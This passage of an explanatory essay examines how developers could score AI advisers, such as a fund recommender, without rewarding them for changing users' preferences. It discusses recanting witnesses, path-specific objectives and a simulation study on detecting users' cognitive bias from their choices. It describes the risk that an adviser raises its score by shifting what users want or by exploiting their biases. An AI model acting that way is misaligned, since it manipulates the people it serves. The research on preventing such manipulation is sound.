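- hard sell: 80 − 0.1 × (60 + 75) = 66.5

The explanation gets a better score than the hard sell, although the hard sell leads to more good choices. The score refers to events that never happened, but the developers can calculate it from three averages in a randomised log. Koch and Imai also show that additive losses of this kind can change the best decision only if there are more than two options, because with two, an ordinary loss can always produce the same recommendations.

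### Combining two worlds that no user inhabits

The uninfluenced-preference target combines the choice a person makes with advice and the preferences they would have without it, and nobody can observe preferences directly. For a single message, developers can address both problems by asking the person to rate the options just before reading it. If a saver rates fund A at 6, then reads the message and buys A, developers can log a reward of 6 and apply inverse-propensity weighting as they would to any other reward.

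Without those earlier ratings, even a perfect experiment may not be enough. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) study scores that count a treatment's effect along some causal paths and block it along others. They call a variable a recanting witness if the treatment affects it along a counted path and it then affects the result along both a counted path and a blocked one. To calculate the score, researchers would have to give this variable the value it has with the treatment on the counted path and the value it has without the treatment on the blocked one. Experiments can't identify the score if a recanting witness exists, but they can if none exists and no hidden factor affects more than one variable in the causal diagram.

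In one of their examples, AZT, an AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both medicines may affect survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is a recanting witness because it affects survival directly and also determines who takes antibiotics. The question requires pneumonia to occur as it does with AZT for the first effect, but as it does without AZT for the second. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

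The proof constructs two models that give the same results in every experiment, like Wu and Wang's two groups of patients. The models differ only in which treated and untreated values belong to the same person, and a score with a recanting witness depends on that pairing.

In the fund diagram, a saver's state of mind θ is a recanting witness even for a single message, because the uninfluenced-preference target lets the message change θ where θ determines the choice, but not where θ is used to evaluate that choice. This is why the informative message in one of the earlier examples could score either 7.0 or 5.0 without contradicting any experiment.

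The stricter objective that Farquhar and colleagues propose avoids the problem for one message, because it holds the preferences Z at their no-advice values everywhere. Developers can then calculate the score as

Σ E[U | m, z] × P(z | ∅),

where the sum runs over the possible preferences z. Suppose 70% of savers are cautious without the message and 40% are cautious after it. Among those who received the message, cautious savers score 8 on average and bold ones score 3. The ordinary average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0, while the path-specific score is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5.

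This calculation requires randomly assigned messages and a way to measure preferences in both groups. Every preference in the silent group must also occur among the people who received the message, a condition that failed in the mobile game with the mace. The calculation also requires that no hidden factor affect both preferences and results. For example, if wealthy savers are bolder and also get better returns, bold savers' results partly reflect their wealth.

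### Why a second message makes it harder

The stricter objective also has a recanting witness once the adviser sends several messages. Suppose January's advice changes a saver's bank balance. In February, the balance affects what the saver can buy, and this effect counts towards the score. The balance also affects the saver's taste for risk, and the objective blocks this effect. To calculate the score, the developers would need to know how the saver would behave with the balance that the advice produced and the tastes that a different balance would have produced.

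This is why experiments can't identify Farquhar and colleagues' objective beyond one time step. Their summary of Avin and colleagues' theorem contains a stray "no" that reverses its meaning. The witness they name, the ordinary part of the world after the first action, still fits the correct version.

Developers can add assumptions to make up for the missing data. Avin and colleagues mention that the problem disappears in linear models, where a given change in one variable has the same effect on everyone. In a simulation, the programmer can run the same simulated person twice. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that milder assumptions might give a range of possible answers. The models of preference change that researchers have trained on interaction histories also rely on assumptions, since their forecasts depend on a formula that logged data cannot fully confirm.

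*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) offers a way to ask a related question that a future trial could answer. It avoids statements that combine two worlds and defines effects by what would happen in experiments that someone could run. For instance, a company that wants to separate the effect of a message's facts from the effect of its excited tone could send some savers the facts in a flat tone. If the flat version leaves savers' tastes as they would have been with no message, the trial shows what the facts alone do. The paper proves that this approach stays closely tied to the older one except where there is a recanting witness, so it doesn't make the original question answerable in a long relationship.

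### When choices cannot reveal preferences

All these methods depend on measuring preferences, but many logs record only what people chose. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer could use such a log to distinguish people who see the world accurately from people with a cognitive bias. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown probability of success, and gradually learns which is best.

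One kind of biased user misreads results at a constant rate. Suppose two options succeed 50% and 20% of the time, and the user recognises every success but also mistakes 40% of failures for successes. To this user, the options seem to succeed 70% and 52% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that, however long an observer watches, this user's pattern of choices is identical to that of an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often. In their tests, several classifiers did no better than chance at telling the two users apart, even with up to 800 choices per user. An observer who also saw the real results could tell them apart.

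A company that knows the returns on its funds, and not just what savers click on, can check whether a saver who keeps buying a poor fund has had good results from it. Even then, the saver might understand the returns and have another reason to like the fund.

The second kind of bias is confirmation bias, in which people dismiss bad results more readily the more confident they are. It can keep a user choosing an inferior option forever. In one simulation with four options, relative to always picking the best one, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices. An adviser that took those choices as evidence of what the users wanted would keep recommending inferior options.

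An observer can expose confirmation bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users give it up, while strongly biased ones keep choosing it. In the simulations, reliably separating the two groups took 16 rounds if the observer could force users to keep choosing the option, and 27 if it could only wait for them to do so.

The same test cannot detect the bias of some users whose bias is constant. Someone who overlooks a share of successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will see a forced failure just as an unbiased person would. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work for other constant biases, and whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

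They don't recommend the test for real products. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most users away, and they say companies should never fabricate results. They suggest using consenting participants, low stakes and real evidence against the user's belief. Their results come from simulated learners, and detecting a bias doesn't show what the person would want without it.

The table lists what developers need to estimate each target. For every target, they must also assume that the advice given to one person doesn't affect another person's result.

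| Target | Data needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided choice | choices from random silence, a holdout or a natural experiment | silence isn't itself a message; the silent cases cover every kind of situation |
| Uninfluenced preferences, one message | ratings of each option before the message, the message's probability and the later choice | overlap; no hidden confounding; the ratings would not have changed without the message |
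| Uninfluenced preferences, many messages | experiments plus a model of how preferences develop | the model is right about combinations that nobody can observe |
| Post-advice rating | messages, their probabilities and ratings | overlap; no hidden confounding; people who leave no rating resemble those who do |
| Independent outcome | messages, their probabilities and outcomes | overlap; no hidden confounding; the adviser can't raise the measure merely by changing opinions |
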